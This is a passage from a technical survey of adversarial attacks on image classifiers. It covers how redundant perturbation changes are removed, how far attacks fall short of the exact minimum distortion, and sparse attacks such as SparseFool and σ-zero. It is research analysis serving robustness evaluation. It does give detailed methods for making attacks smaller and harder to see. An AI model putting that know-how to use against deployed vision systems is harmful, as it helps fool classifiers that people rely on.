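An attacker who queries someone else's classifier may have too few queries to test every feature. Shi, Wang and Han (2019), in *Curls & Whey*, designed a removal step called Whey optimisation for this situation. Their attack takes its gradients from a substitute network that the attacker controls and checks the results on the target. Once it has an adversarial example, it uses binary search to shrink the whole perturbation towards the decision boundary, then runs Whey optimisation.

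Whey optimisation has two stages. The first groups features by the value of their change and halves all the changes in one group at a time, starting with the largest. The second repeatedly selects features at random, each with a probability of 1%, and sets their changes to zero. If a step in either stage returns the image to its correct label, the attack undoes that step.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of each part on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 pictures, with one Inception network as the substitute and another as the target. The binary search reduced the median L2 norm from 1.31 to 1.11, halving then reduced it to 0.94, and random restoration to 0.84. Whey optimisation thus cut the median by a further 24% after the binary search had removed most of the surplus along a straight line. This fits the earlier finding that much of the excess in some perturbations comes from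 their direction.

The whole attack used 200 queries per image, 40 for each stage of Whey optimisation. A Tiny-ImageNet picture has 12,288 features, so each random selection contains about 123 of them. Even if all 40 selections passed the test, the second stage would restore only about a third of the features. Whey optimisation therefore can't guarantee an irreducible perturbation, and it uses too few queries to test for one.

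Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *L_p-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, use random selections to learn which features matter before removing any. They start from a perturbation made by Sign-OPT, an attack that uses predicted labels to find a direction in which the decision boundary is close. The removal then has three steps:

1. Restore a random selection of features and check the label. Each selection has 10 features on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 on ImageNet.
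2. If the image is still misclassified, raise the scores of the features in the selection, and otherwise lower them. Put the changes back and try another selection.
3. Find a threshold by binary search, and restore every feature that scores above it.

Zhou and colleagues call the matrix of scores the dimension unimportance matrix. A successful test counts for more when the selection made up a large part of the perturbation's L2 norm, since removing a lot without harm is good evidence that the features don't matter. A failed test counts for more when the selection was small, since failing after a small removal is good evidence that one of the removed features matters.

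A feature that doesn't matter still loses points whenever it shares a selection with one that does, so the scores need many tests to become reliable. Sign-OPT used 3,000 of the 4,000 queries in the budget, leaving about 1,000 for removal. With that many queries, each MNIST feature appears in about 13 selections, but each CIFAR-10 feature appears in only about three.

The threshold search checks the label with all the selected features restored together, a safeguard that Nguyen and colleagues' autoencoder, with its fixed thresholds, lacked. But binary search relies on the attack succeeding at every threshold above some value and failing at every threshold below it. Otherwise, the search may miss a better threshold. It also never individually tests the features that stay changed.

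The table compares this method with Sign-OPT at the same total number of queries, for untargeted attacks on 100 images from each dataset.

| Dataset | Queries | Median L2, Sign-OPT | Median L2, with removal | Left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 1.54 | 1.41 | 46.9% |
| MNIST | 14,000 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 7.5% |
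| ImageNet | 4,000 | 5.71 | 4.76 | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | 160,000 | 1.21 | 0.32 | 10.2% |

The abstract gives the MNIST result as 8.1% lower L2 with 47% of pixels unchanged, but the medians imply 8.4% lower L2. The success rate rose by 8.1 percentage points, from 46.0% to 54.1%, so that number may have been reported as the L2 reduction by mistake. The L2 reduction compares two attacks and doesn't measure how much removal shortened a given perturbation.

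On all three datasets, the removal step restored less as the number of queries grew. Zhou and colleagues explain that Sign-OPT estimates the gradient better with more queries, which leaves fewer unneeded changes. This supports unfinished optimisation as a cause of redundancy. The step also restored less in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones, and in targeted attacks it left 29% of MNIST, 9% of CIFAR-10 and 2% of ImageNet pixels unchanged.

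The last ImageNet result is hard to attribute to removal. To cut the L2 norm from 1.21 to 0.32, the restored features would need to account for 93% of the perturbation's squared length, but they made up only 10% of the image. Nothing in Sign-OPT's method should concentrate unneeded changes in so few features. Some other difference between the two runs seems more likely, although Zhou and colleagues say they used the same images for every attack.

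An L-infinity version left 60% to 78% of the pixels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 images unchanged, but its median L-infinity norm was higher than Sign-OPT's in three of the four tests on those datasets. The removal step took queries that Sign-OPT could have used to reduce the largest changes.

Removing changes from a whole region at a time also saves queries. *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (2021) does this patch by patch, using only predicted labels. It targets vision transformers, which divide an image into patches before processing it. A single necessary pixel keeps its whole patch changed, so the perturbation may still contain many redundant pixels even when no more patches can be removed.

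### How the methods compare

The table covers only the removal steps. Nguyen and colleagues' greedy search is included for comparison.

| Method | Access needed | Cost of removal | Re-optimises | Guarantee beyond a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | Gradients | One L2 attack per frozen pixel | Fully | One further removal failed |
| Pointwise | Labels | At least one query per changed pixel | No | Irreducible |
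| Whey optimisation | Labels | 80 queries on Tiny-ImageNet, 300 on ImageNet | No, but halves some changes | None |
| GreedyFool | Labels, after an attack that needs gradients | Up to 10 runs per pixel at a limit of 10 | Rescales only | Each remaining pixel failed one test, perhaps an early one |
| Unimportance matrix | Labels | About a quarter of the query budget | No | None |
| Greedy block search | Labels | Up to 1,177 runs on MNIST | No | Each remaining feature failed one test, if the last pass uses single features |

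An attacker could add the pointwise attack's final passes to any of these methods and obtain an irreducible perturbation. This would take few queries after Carlini and Wagner's attack or GreedyFool, which typically leave a few hundred changed pixels or fewer. But Zhou and colleagues' attack, given 4,000 queries on ImageNet, leaves about 71% of the image changed. A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 features, so a single pass would take roughly 100,000 queries, about 25 times as many as the whole attack was allowed.

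## How much can be deleted at random or by region before the attack fails?

A quicker kind of experiment restores part of the attacked image to its original values, without first checking which changes matter, and measures how much of the attack's effect remains. The restored part can be a random selection of features, a frequency band or a square region. These experiments take little enough computation to run on thousands of ImageNet pictures and on much larger networks than LeNet-5 and AlexNet.

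### Restoring features at random

Niu, Yang and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, used FGSM and PGD to attack ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier, on 10,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. They limited each feature's change to 1, 2, 4 or 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, then removed a random 30% to 80% of each perturbation.

The network classified 79% of the clean pictures correctly, but only 11% after FGSM with a limit of 8. Removing 80% of the perturbation raised accuracy to only 17%. Removing half made almost no difference with limits of 4 and 8. With a limit of 1, it improved accuracy, but the result was still nearly 30 percentage points below the clean figure. Removing the perturbation from random patches instead of scattered features didn't help either.

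Niu and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, but a more specific explanation for the FGSM results is that the limit was far higher than the attack needed. If the features' effects on the margin add up, restoring a random 80% of them leaves about a fifth of the total effect. A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 features, and if all were equally useful, that remainder would typically vary by only about 0.5% from one random selection to another. Restoring 80% of the features should therefore have much the same effect as shrinking every change to a fifth of its size, which for FGSM means lowering the limit from 8 to 1.6.

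The paper's figures fit this prediction. In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, accuracy under full FGSM perturbations was 16.4% with a limit of 1 and 11% with a limit of 2, close to the 17% after deletion. Restoring half the features at a limit of 8 should be like lowering the limit to 4, where accuracy was 9.6%, so we would expect no improvement.

Random deletion therefore mostly measures how far the attack overshot the decision boundary. If the effects of the individual changes are additive, an attack survives losing a random 80% of them only if its final margin for the wrong class is more than four times the clean input's margin for the correct class. FGSM can easily overshoot that far.

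The accuracy figures are averages over the whole collection, so they don't show that each picture kept its adversarial label. At least 62% of the pictures (79% minus 17%) had the right label when clean and a wrong one after 80% of the perturbation was deleted, but some may have changed from one wrong label to another. Both attacks also had fixed budgets, so the figures are weak evidence of how much of a minimum-norm attack's perturbation could be deleted before the attack failed.

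### Removing frequency bands

Niu and colleagues also split each perturbation with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse patterns from fine ones. It produces four bands, each with a quarter as many values as the original: a coarse average (LL), horizontal detail (LH), vertical detail (HL) and diagonal detail (HH). They removed one or more bands from PGD perturbations, recombined the rest and measured accuracy again.

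| Bands removed | Limit 8 | Limit 4 | Limit 2 | Limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 2% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| LH | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| HL | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| HH | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| LL, LH and HL | 70% | 70% | 70% | 72% |

The full PGD perturbation reduced accuracy to at most 0.5% in the 1,000-picture test. The attack still worked after any single band was removed, though removing the coarse band weakened it most. Diagonal detail mattered least, since removing it changed almost nothing and, on its own, it lowered accuracy by only 7 to 9 percentage points from the clean 79%, even with a limit of 8.

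Removing all three detail bands and keeping only the coarse one also left a strong attack. Either the coarse band or the detail bands could therefore produce most of the attack's effect alone, so each is redundant only while the other remains. A defence that filters out only high frequencies would leave the coarse band in place.

Which part of the perturbation is deleted matters as much as how much is deleted. Removing the LL, LH and HL bands deletes three-quarters of the wavelet coefficients and recovers most of the accuracy, while restoring 80% of the features at random did little against FGSM with a limit of 8. The two tests used different attacks, but Niu and colleagues report similar band results for FGSM. Random deletion weakens every band, including the coarse one (LL), but doesn't fully remove any of them.

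*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) uses a more flexible version of this test on convolutional networks and vision transformers. It removes the perturbation's high frequencies by replacing all the adversarial image's frequencies above a cut-off with those of the original image. It also does the reverse, replacing the frequencies below the cut-off. Moving the cut-off shows how accuracy changes as the band widens, which a fixed split into four bands can't do.

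*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) masks the perturbation's frequency components from the start of the attack, so that the attack can use only low, middle, high or randomly chosen ones. In one setting, the mask keeps 128 × 128 of 299 × 299 components, or 18.3%. This differs from deleting components of a finished perturbation, because the attack can make up for the missing components by changing the others more.

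### Leaving out one region at a time

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the effect of each region separately. They divided ImageNet pictures into squares of 13 × 13 pixels, which makes 529 regions in a 299 × 299 picture. For each region i, they restored the original pixels, ran the network and computed

- d₀ = max(Z₀(x′ − δᵢ) − Z₀(x′), ξ)
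- dₜ = max(Zₜ(x′) − Zₜ(x′ − δᵢ), ξ)
- sᵢ = d₀ + dₜ

Here δᵢ is the part of the perturbation inside the region, Z₀ is the true label's score, Zₜ is the target label's score and ξ is a small positive number. The first term measures how much the true label's score rises when the region is restored, and the second measures how much the target label's score falls. Their sum sᵢ is the region's sensitivity score.

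If the true label stays in second place and neither term is raised to the floor ξ, sᵢ equals the fall in the margin. When the floor applies, the two can differ. If restoring a region raises the true label's score by 0.5 and the target's by 0.4, the margin falls by only 0.1, but sᵢ is about 0.5. A region whose perturbation hindered the attack on both scores gets 2ξ, the same as a region with no effect.

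We can still use the score to find redundant regions. Three of the four attacks in the study use Carlini and Wagner's loss with κ = 1, so a finished example should have a margin of about 1. Restoring a region with a score below 1 would then preserve the adversarial label unless a third label overtook the target. Xu and colleagues don't report how many regions score below 1.

They instead asked whether attacks make larger changes where the network is more sensitive. On 5,000 adversarial examples from two ImageNet networks, they compared each region's score with the L2 norm of its changes. The four attacks were:

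- IFGSM, the iterated sign method;
- Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack;
- EAD, which penalises both the L1 and L2 norms;
- Str-attack, which penalises the number and size of changed regions.

The correlation was highest for Str-attack and lowest for IFGSM. Xu and colleagues attribute IFGSM's low correlation to its use of the gradient's sign, which changes every pixel.

A linear classifier shows the same pattern. At its smallest L2 perturbation, regions rank in the same order by size as by effect, while a sign step gives every region nearly the same norm. A low correlation between size and effect therefore suggests that some changes are large relative to their effect, but it doesn't show how many could be removed.

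Like the single-feature test, the score can miss regions that can substitute for one another. Suppose changing region A, region B or both raises the margin from −1 to 1. Restoring only one region leaves the margin at 1, so each appears to have no effect, but restoring both defeats the attack.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint reward, avoids this by averaging a region's effect over all combinations of the others. Each region in the example gets a value of 1, half of the total rise. In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to find groups of pixels whose changes help or hinder one another. They computed the target's score minus the true label's score with different sets of pixels restored. An exact calculation covers every subset, so they estimated the values by sampling.

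In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues divided the image into an 8 × 8 grid and measured how much the norm an attack needed fell when it could change a given region. They reran the attack for each combination of regions. Because an attack must have some pixels to change, they added a narrow border around the image that it could always use.

They compared an L2 attack with an L-infinity attack on three networks and four datasets, using an overlap measure that equals 1 for identical maps. The two attacks' maps of regional importance overlapped by 0.68 to 0.76 on average, while their maps of how much each region changed overlapped by only 0.47 to 0.67. The attacks depended on similar regions, but the L-infinity attack spread its changes more evenly. Each average covers only ten samples, but the result agrees with the low correlation for IFGSM.

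### Attacking again inside a region

Xu and colleagues then confined the four attacks to the most sensitive regions. They ranked the regions by score, excluded the lowest-scoring ones until these made up 30% of the total, and reran each attack on the rest. The table gives the average norms on the ResNet before and after the restriction.

| Attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
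| IFGSM | 266,031 → 61,055 | 1,122.56 → 176.08 | 2.625 → 1.87 | 0.017 → 0.035 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 268,117 → 21,103 | 183.65 → 134.26 | 0.697 → 0.727 | 0.028 → 0.029 |
| EAD | 66,584 → 20,147 | 42.57 → 63.28 | 1.520 → 1.233 | 0.234 → 0.096 |
| Str-attack | 30,823 → 18,744 | 119.76 → 110.54 | 1.250 → 1.132 | 0.105 → 0.087 |

The confined attacks always succeeded, except IFGSM on the ResNet, which succeeded in 96.7% of cases. On the other network, Inception v3, every norm changed in the same direction as on the ResNet.

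Xu and colleagues conclude that many changes are redundant and can be removed without making the attack less successful or increasing any norm other than L0. Their table only partly supports this. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to change 92% fewer features, but its L2 norm rose by 4%. EAD's L1 norm rose by 49%, and IFGSM's L-infinity norm doubled. Each attack did worse on a norm that it penalises or limits, as expected, since restricting it to fewer features can't bring that norm below its true minimum.

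These reductions come from re-optimising the attack, and restoring the less sensitive regions alone might have made many of the examples fail. If the scores reflect additive contributions, restoring those regions would undo 30% of the rise in the margin. With a final margin of 1, an attack would still succeed only if the clean margin was above about −2.3.

Re-optimising also increases the perturbation's norm. In a linear classifier, removing the features that supply 30% of the rise would multiply the smallest L2 norm by 1/√0.7, an increase of about 20%. The observed increase was only 4%. Perhaps the floor in the score made the weaker regions seem more important than they were, or the first run had stopped short of its minimum.

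A poorly chosen region can make the attack much harder. In one example, Xu and colleagues made a network classify an image of a flatworm as a knot by changing only the area that the network relied on most to recognise the flatworm. The largest L2 distortion in any region rose from 0.25 to 1.2. The confined attack could not change another area, where the original perturbation had raised the score for "knot".

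In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) chose regions without considering sensitivity. They multiplied each step of an iterated sign attack by a mask that allowed changes only in a central square, an outer frame or a random selection of pixels. Each type of mask had three sizes, covering roughly 17%, 28% and 45% of the image. The attack had no norm limit or distance penalty. They generated examples on AlexNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-50 and counted only those that also fooled another of these networks.

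The smallest central square, 90 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 picture, lowered the average L2 norm for all six pairs of networks, by 6% to 48%. Across all three sizes, central squares lowered the average in 14 of 18 comparisons, against 4 of 18 for frames and 5 of 18 for random pixels. According to the abstract, masking can also reduce the L-infinity norm, depending on the region, but the average L-infinity norm rose for every mask and every pair. By the paper's count, it fell for 43% of individual pictures.

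A single sign step on a linear classifier shows why L2 can fall while L-infinity rises. The small square contains 16% of the pixels. If those pixels supplied half of the attack's effect, an attack restricted to them would have to double each change, which doubles L-infinity. L2 would still fall by about 20%, because far fewer pixels change. L2 falls only if the square supplies more than 40% of the effect.

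The averages may make confinement look better than it is, because they include only the examples that still fooled the second network. With the smallest masks, only 52% to 73% did, and the excluded pictures were probably harder. It is fairer to compare each successful example with its own unrestricted version, and 77% to 85% of them had a lower L2 norm than that version. But the attack that produced the unrestricted versions was not designed to keep L2 small.

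Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, repeated the idea on Inception v3 with 50 images and a central mask that, by their description, left 75%, 50% or 25% of the pixels free. With the smallest mask, PGD's success rate fell from 100% to 36%, and Carlini and Wagner's fell from 82% to 72%. FGSM's fell from 76% to 22%, but its "success" meant only halving the network's confidence in its prediction. The range between the largest and smallest change grew by 289% for PGD and 114% for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

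The masks seem to have been smaller than described. FGSM changes nearly every pixel it is free to change by the same amount, so its average change over the whole picture should fall in proportion to the free area. The average fell by 43%, 74% and 94%, which fits masks whose width, not area, was 75%, 50% or 25% of the picture's. The smallest mask would then have covered about 6% of the pixels. The lower average change, which Reddy and Gujral present as better imperceptibility, comes largely from leaving most of the picture unchanged, since the changes inside the masks grew.

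The choice of features matters much less if an attack can change them by large enough amounts. *LP-BFGS attack* (2022) optimised the changes to 1,000 of the 196,608 features per image. It succeeded 97.6% of the time with the features that an attribution method rated most influential, 94.7% with random ones and 69.12% with those rated least influential. Keeping a random 1,000 features of a finished perturbation at their existing values would preserve only about 0.5% of its effect, if the effects of individual features add up.

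### Why the percentages can't be compared

On the four-feature classifier (weights 4, 3, 2 and 1), the sign step raises the margin from −5 to 5, and each test gives a different percentage for this step.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a random half | Share of selections that keep the label | 2 of 6 pairs, or 33% |
| Restore each feature alone | Share of features that are redundant | 4 of 4, or 100% |
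| Greedy restoration in reading order | Share of changes removed from this image | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Greedy restoration, smallest weight first | Share of changes removed from this image | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Attack again using only features 1 and 2 | Fall in L2 norm | From 2 to about 1, or 50% |

Niu and colleagues set the amount of random deletion at 80% and then measured how often the attack survived. Nguyen and colleagues used greedy restoration, which requires the label to survive, and found that they could remove 82% to 95%. The two studies also used different networks, datasets and rules for what counts as a successful attack.

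Leave-one-out scores are in the same units as the network's scores, so they have to be divided by their total to give percentages. Xu and colleagues used a cut-off of 30% of the total score, but for Carlini and Wagner's attack this excluded roughly 92% of the features.

Random deletion and greedy restoration can both identify changes that are removable together. If an image keeps its adversarial label after losing a random 80% of its changes, then 80% is a lower bound on the size of its largest jointly removable set. But an image can lose that label in every random deletion tried at that size and still have a removable set that a search would find. Niu and colleagues could have obtained the lower bound for each image just by recording whether it kept its adversarial label after each deletion.

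## How far is the remaining perturbation from the smallest possible one?

Restoring features to their original values shortens a perturbation, but what remains can still be much longer than the smallest change that produces the adversarial label. To close that gap, an attacker has to give features new values rather than only undo changes.

The four-feature classifier with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 has both gaps. The table starts from the sign step. The perturbations in its last three rows end exactly on the boundary, where the margin is zero, so a real attack would have to go slightly further.

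| Procedure | Changes to the four features | L0 | L2 | L2 above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 119% |
| Restore in reading order | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 90% |
| Restore weakest first | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 55% |
| Change only the strongest feature | 1.25, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 37% |
| Halve every change | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Smallest L2 perturbation | 0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 4 | 0.91 | 0% |

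The better removal order closes about half of the total L2 gap to the smallest possible perturbation, and the worse one closes a quarter. Changing only the strongest feature beats both in L0 and L2, but restoring features can't produce that perturbation, because the sign step changed the strongest feature by 1 and it needs a change of 1.25. Halving every change restores no features and still gives a lower L2 norm than either removal order. Surplus margin used to restore features is no longer available for shrinking the perturbation, and in this example shrinking lowers the L2 norm more.

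An irreducible perturbation can be arbitrarily far from the minimum. Suppose one feature has a weight of 100, another 100 features have a weight of 1 each, and the clean margin is −99.5. After a sign step of size 1, restoring the strong feature leaves a margin of 0.5, so the attack still succeeds. Restoring any weak feature as well would lower the margin to −0.5, so the remaining perturbation is irreducible, with an L2 norm of 10. The smallest successful perturbation has an L2 norm of about 0.99, and changing only the strong feature by 1 would also have worked, with a norm of 1.

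### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

Checking a proposed adversarial example takes only a distance measurement and one run of the network. Finding one within a given distance, or proving that none exists, is much harder. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that for ReLU classifiers, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given L-infinity distance is NP-complete. The paper extends the result to other Lp norms and to targeted attacks.

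The proof constructs a ReLU network that computes a logical formula, so attacking the network means finding inputs that make the formula true. This problem is 3SAT, which is NP-complete. The networks are built for the proof, and training might never produce them, so the result applies to the worst case and doesn't show how hard a typical trained network is to attack.

In practice, the smallest perturbation is hard to find because there can be so many regions in which the network is linear. Within one region, finding the smallest L1 or L-infinity perturbation is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But each on/off pattern of the ReLUs can give a separate region, and even 70 ReLUs allow more than 10²¹ patterns.

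### How exact solvers find it

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. They ran a binary search starting from the distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack had reached. Each result either lowered the upper limit on the true minimum or raised the lower limit, until the two were within 0.001 of each other. This takes six halvings from a starting distance of 0.063.

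Reluplex originally handled only L-infinity. To measure L1, Carlini and colleagues wrote each absolute value |x| as ReLU(2x) − x. This adds one ReLU for each of the 784 features of an MNIST digit, which slows the search.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the whole problem into one that general-purpose optimisation software can solve. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. They add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

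y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

These constraints force y to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal z when a is 1. The solver can then minimise the distance directly. It typically starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose solution is a lower bound on the distance. It then fixes the a's one at a time and drops any branch whose lower bound is greater than the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

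Many ReLUs don't need such a variable. If z can't be negative for any image within the permitted distance, the ReLU is always on, and if z can't be positive, it is always off. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per feature, an average of only 121 could switch within that distance. Tjeng and colleagues found minimum L-infinity perturbations two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

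The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms need no extra 0-or-1 variables. L0 would need one for each feature, to record whether the feature changed. The same encoding could also measure the first gap exactly if the solver were limited to choosing between each feature's original and attacked values. The selection with the fewest changes would then give the largest jointly removable set.

Network size remains the main obstacle to finding the smallest perturbation. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) proposed a faster encoding, but for the smallest L1 perturbation, only smaller MNIST networks were manageable with all the encodings it compared.

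### How close attacks come on small networks

Carlini and colleagues targeted all nine wrong labels for each of ten MNIST digits, giving 90 attacks per setting. Their network had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. They also trained a second version on adversarial examples. The table covers only cases where Reluplex finished.

| Network and norm | Cases finished | Carlini and Wagner, mean | Exact minimum, mean | Average improvement |
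|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column is often larger than the two means imply. In the bottom row, for example, the mean distance fell by only about 1%. This is probably because the last column averages the percentages of the individual cases, so a large percentage gain on a small perturbation counts as much as the same percentage gain on a large one.

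The finished cases on the ordinary network were also the easier ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack had a mean L-infinity distance of 0.042 on them, compared with 0.063 on all 90 cases, so the gap on the unfinished cases is uncertain.

In many cases the exact minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's perturbation. Carlini and colleagues attribute this gap to local minima and offer direct evidence. When they started the attack a small step from the original image towards the nearest adversarial example, gradient descent found that example. Small steps in random directions helped little. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example.

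This is better support for local minima than Nguyen and colleagues had, but it applies to the second gap. An attack that stops at a local minimum of L1 or L2 usually leaves no features to restore, however far it is from the best solution. The greedy search in Nguyễn's thesis barely shortened Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, which is consistent with this. However, the networks and norms differ, and Carlini, Katz and colleagues did not try restoring features.

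Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison on over 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured distance in L-infinity and tested nine networks per dataset (three designs, each trained in three ways), with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They computed the exact distances with MIPVerify, the solver by Tjeng and colleagues. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours. The table shows how much the attacks' average distances exceeded the exact ones in the more thorough of two settings.

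| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel and Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Best of seven attacks for each image | 4.1% | 2.2% |

For FGSM and PGD, Marro and Lombardi searched for the smallest perturbation limit at which the attack still worked, so these figures exclude nearly all the surplus margin. Most of FGSM's 44% therefore comes from its direction. Restoring features wouldn't help either, since it rarely lowers the L-infinity norm.

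No single attack was best on both datasets. The Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original, did badly on average on CIFAR-10. But it was the most useful attack in the group on MNIST, where leaving it out raised the excess from 4.1% to 6.8%. Different attacks find different adversarial examples, so keeping the smallest perturbation from several attacks avoids many of the poor results.

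On CIFAR-10, the best of the seven attacks came within 1/255 of the exact distance for 98% of images. That is one step of an 8-bit pixel value, so the perturbation in a saved image could hardly have been smaller. On MNIST, the attacks came that close for 80% of images.

These results probably overstate how close the attacks get to the smallest perturbation. Marro and Lombardi spent about three months tuning the attacks by hand, and with faster settings PGD's excess on MNIST rose from 11% to 16%. They also left out the images for which the solver didn't reach an exact answer, 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. The networks were also weak. Those with standard training classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

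Tjeng and colleagues measured how often PGD misses an adversarial example that exists within a fixed perturbation limit. They compared PGD's results with exact results on networks of the same design, each trained to resist the limit being tested. At a limit of 0.1 on MNIST, the network misclassified 1.89% of clean images, PGD raised the error to 4.11%, and the true worst-case error was 4.38%. PGD therefore found an adversarial example for 89% of the correctly classified images that had one. At a limit of 0.4, the three error rates were 26.13%, 39.22% and 48.98%, and PGD found an adversarial example for only 57% of such images.

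PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example within the limit when the exact minimum was close to that limit, as we would expect if it typically overestimates the distance by a modest amount. But we can't tell from a miss how much longer PGD's perturbation would have had to be.

### When no exact answer is available

For networks that exact solvers can't handle, other programs can prove a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation, and any successful attack gives an upper bound, but the two are often far apart. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found that on ten MNIST digits, PGD's perturbations were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the proven lower bounds, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. If the bounds differ by a factor of 5, PGD's perturbation could be anywhere from optimal to five times as large as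 necessary.

Much of that gap probably comes from the lower bounds. Tjeng and colleagues found that, on small MNIST networks where they knew the exact minimum, the best L-infinity lower bound was less than half of it. The attacks in Marro and Lombardi's study gave upper bounds that were much closer to the true minimum.

Researchers therefore compare attacks on large networks with the best result that any attack has found. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, scores this comparison with a measure called optimality. It compares each attack's security evaluation curve, which shows how a network's accuracy falls as the permitted perturbation grows, with a reference curve. The reference curve uses the smallest successful perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. An attack scores 1 if its curve matches the reference curve throughout, and less the further its curve lies above it.

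Using the whole curve matters because a single limit can be misleading. Suppose one attack fools 60% of images at a limit of 0.1 and 80% at 0.3, while another fools 50% at 0.1 and 95% at 0.3. An evaluator who tested only at 0.1 would rank the first attack higher, even though the second fools more images at 0.3.

Cinà and colleagues found attacks that do well under most of the norms they tested. They also found serious errors in attack libraries that keep some methods from running properly. A perturbation can therefore be larger than necessary because of a bug, in which case we can learn little from it about the attack's objective.

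An AttackBench score of 1 means only that no tested attack did better, so a new attack can lower the scores of all the existing ones. Marro and Lombardi's results suggest that the best of several attacks is a good reference on small networks, but nobody can run the same check on a large one. AttackBench also covers only attacks that use gradients, and it ranks them without adding a separate step to remove redundant perturbations.

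### Attacks that look for few changes from the start

The gap to the minimum matters most for L0, the norm that removal reduces directly. An attack can search for a sparse perturbation, one that changes few features, while it can still adjust those features' values.

SparseFool (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) uses DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and treats the boundary there as flat. It then looks for the smallest L1 change that crosses this flat boundary. It changes the feature with the largest weight as far as necessary, and changes the next one only if the first reaches the end of its range. If the network still gives the original label, SparseFool repeats the procedure from the new point.

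In the four-feature example, SparseFool would change only the first feature, by 1.25. If no feature could change by more than 1, SparseFool would change the first by 1 and the second by 0.33. The L2 norm would then be 1.05, compared with 1.41 for the better removal order.

A small L1 norm doesn't guarantee the smallest L0 norm. Suppose the strongest feature can move by only 0.1 before it reaches white. The L1 solution still changes that feature first because it gives the most margin per unit of change, even if a weaker feature with more room to move could have caused the misclassification alone.

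*σ-zero* works on L0 more directly. Counting changed features gives no useful gradient, so the attack replaces the count with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a feature, a change of 0.01 as 0.09 and a change of 0.001 as 0.001. The pull towards zero is strongest for changes of about 0.02, where it is over a thousand times as strong as for a change of 0.5. The attack therefore pushes out small changes and leaves large ones almost alone.

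The attack tries to cause misclassification while the image is classified correctly, and reduces the approximate count of changed features whenever the image is misclassified. It also sets changes below a threshold to zero, and raises that threshold while it is succeeding. In effect, this restores the weakest features during the search, so the changes to the remaining features can grow to compensate, which isn't possible when features are restored after the attack.

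In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, *σ-zero* reports a higher success rate, fewer changed features and better efficiency than competing sparse attacks. This shows that the earlier attacks changed more features than they needed to. It doesn't show how many fewer features the new attack could change, because no exact L0 minima are available for networks of that size.

### Limiting each change during an L1 attack

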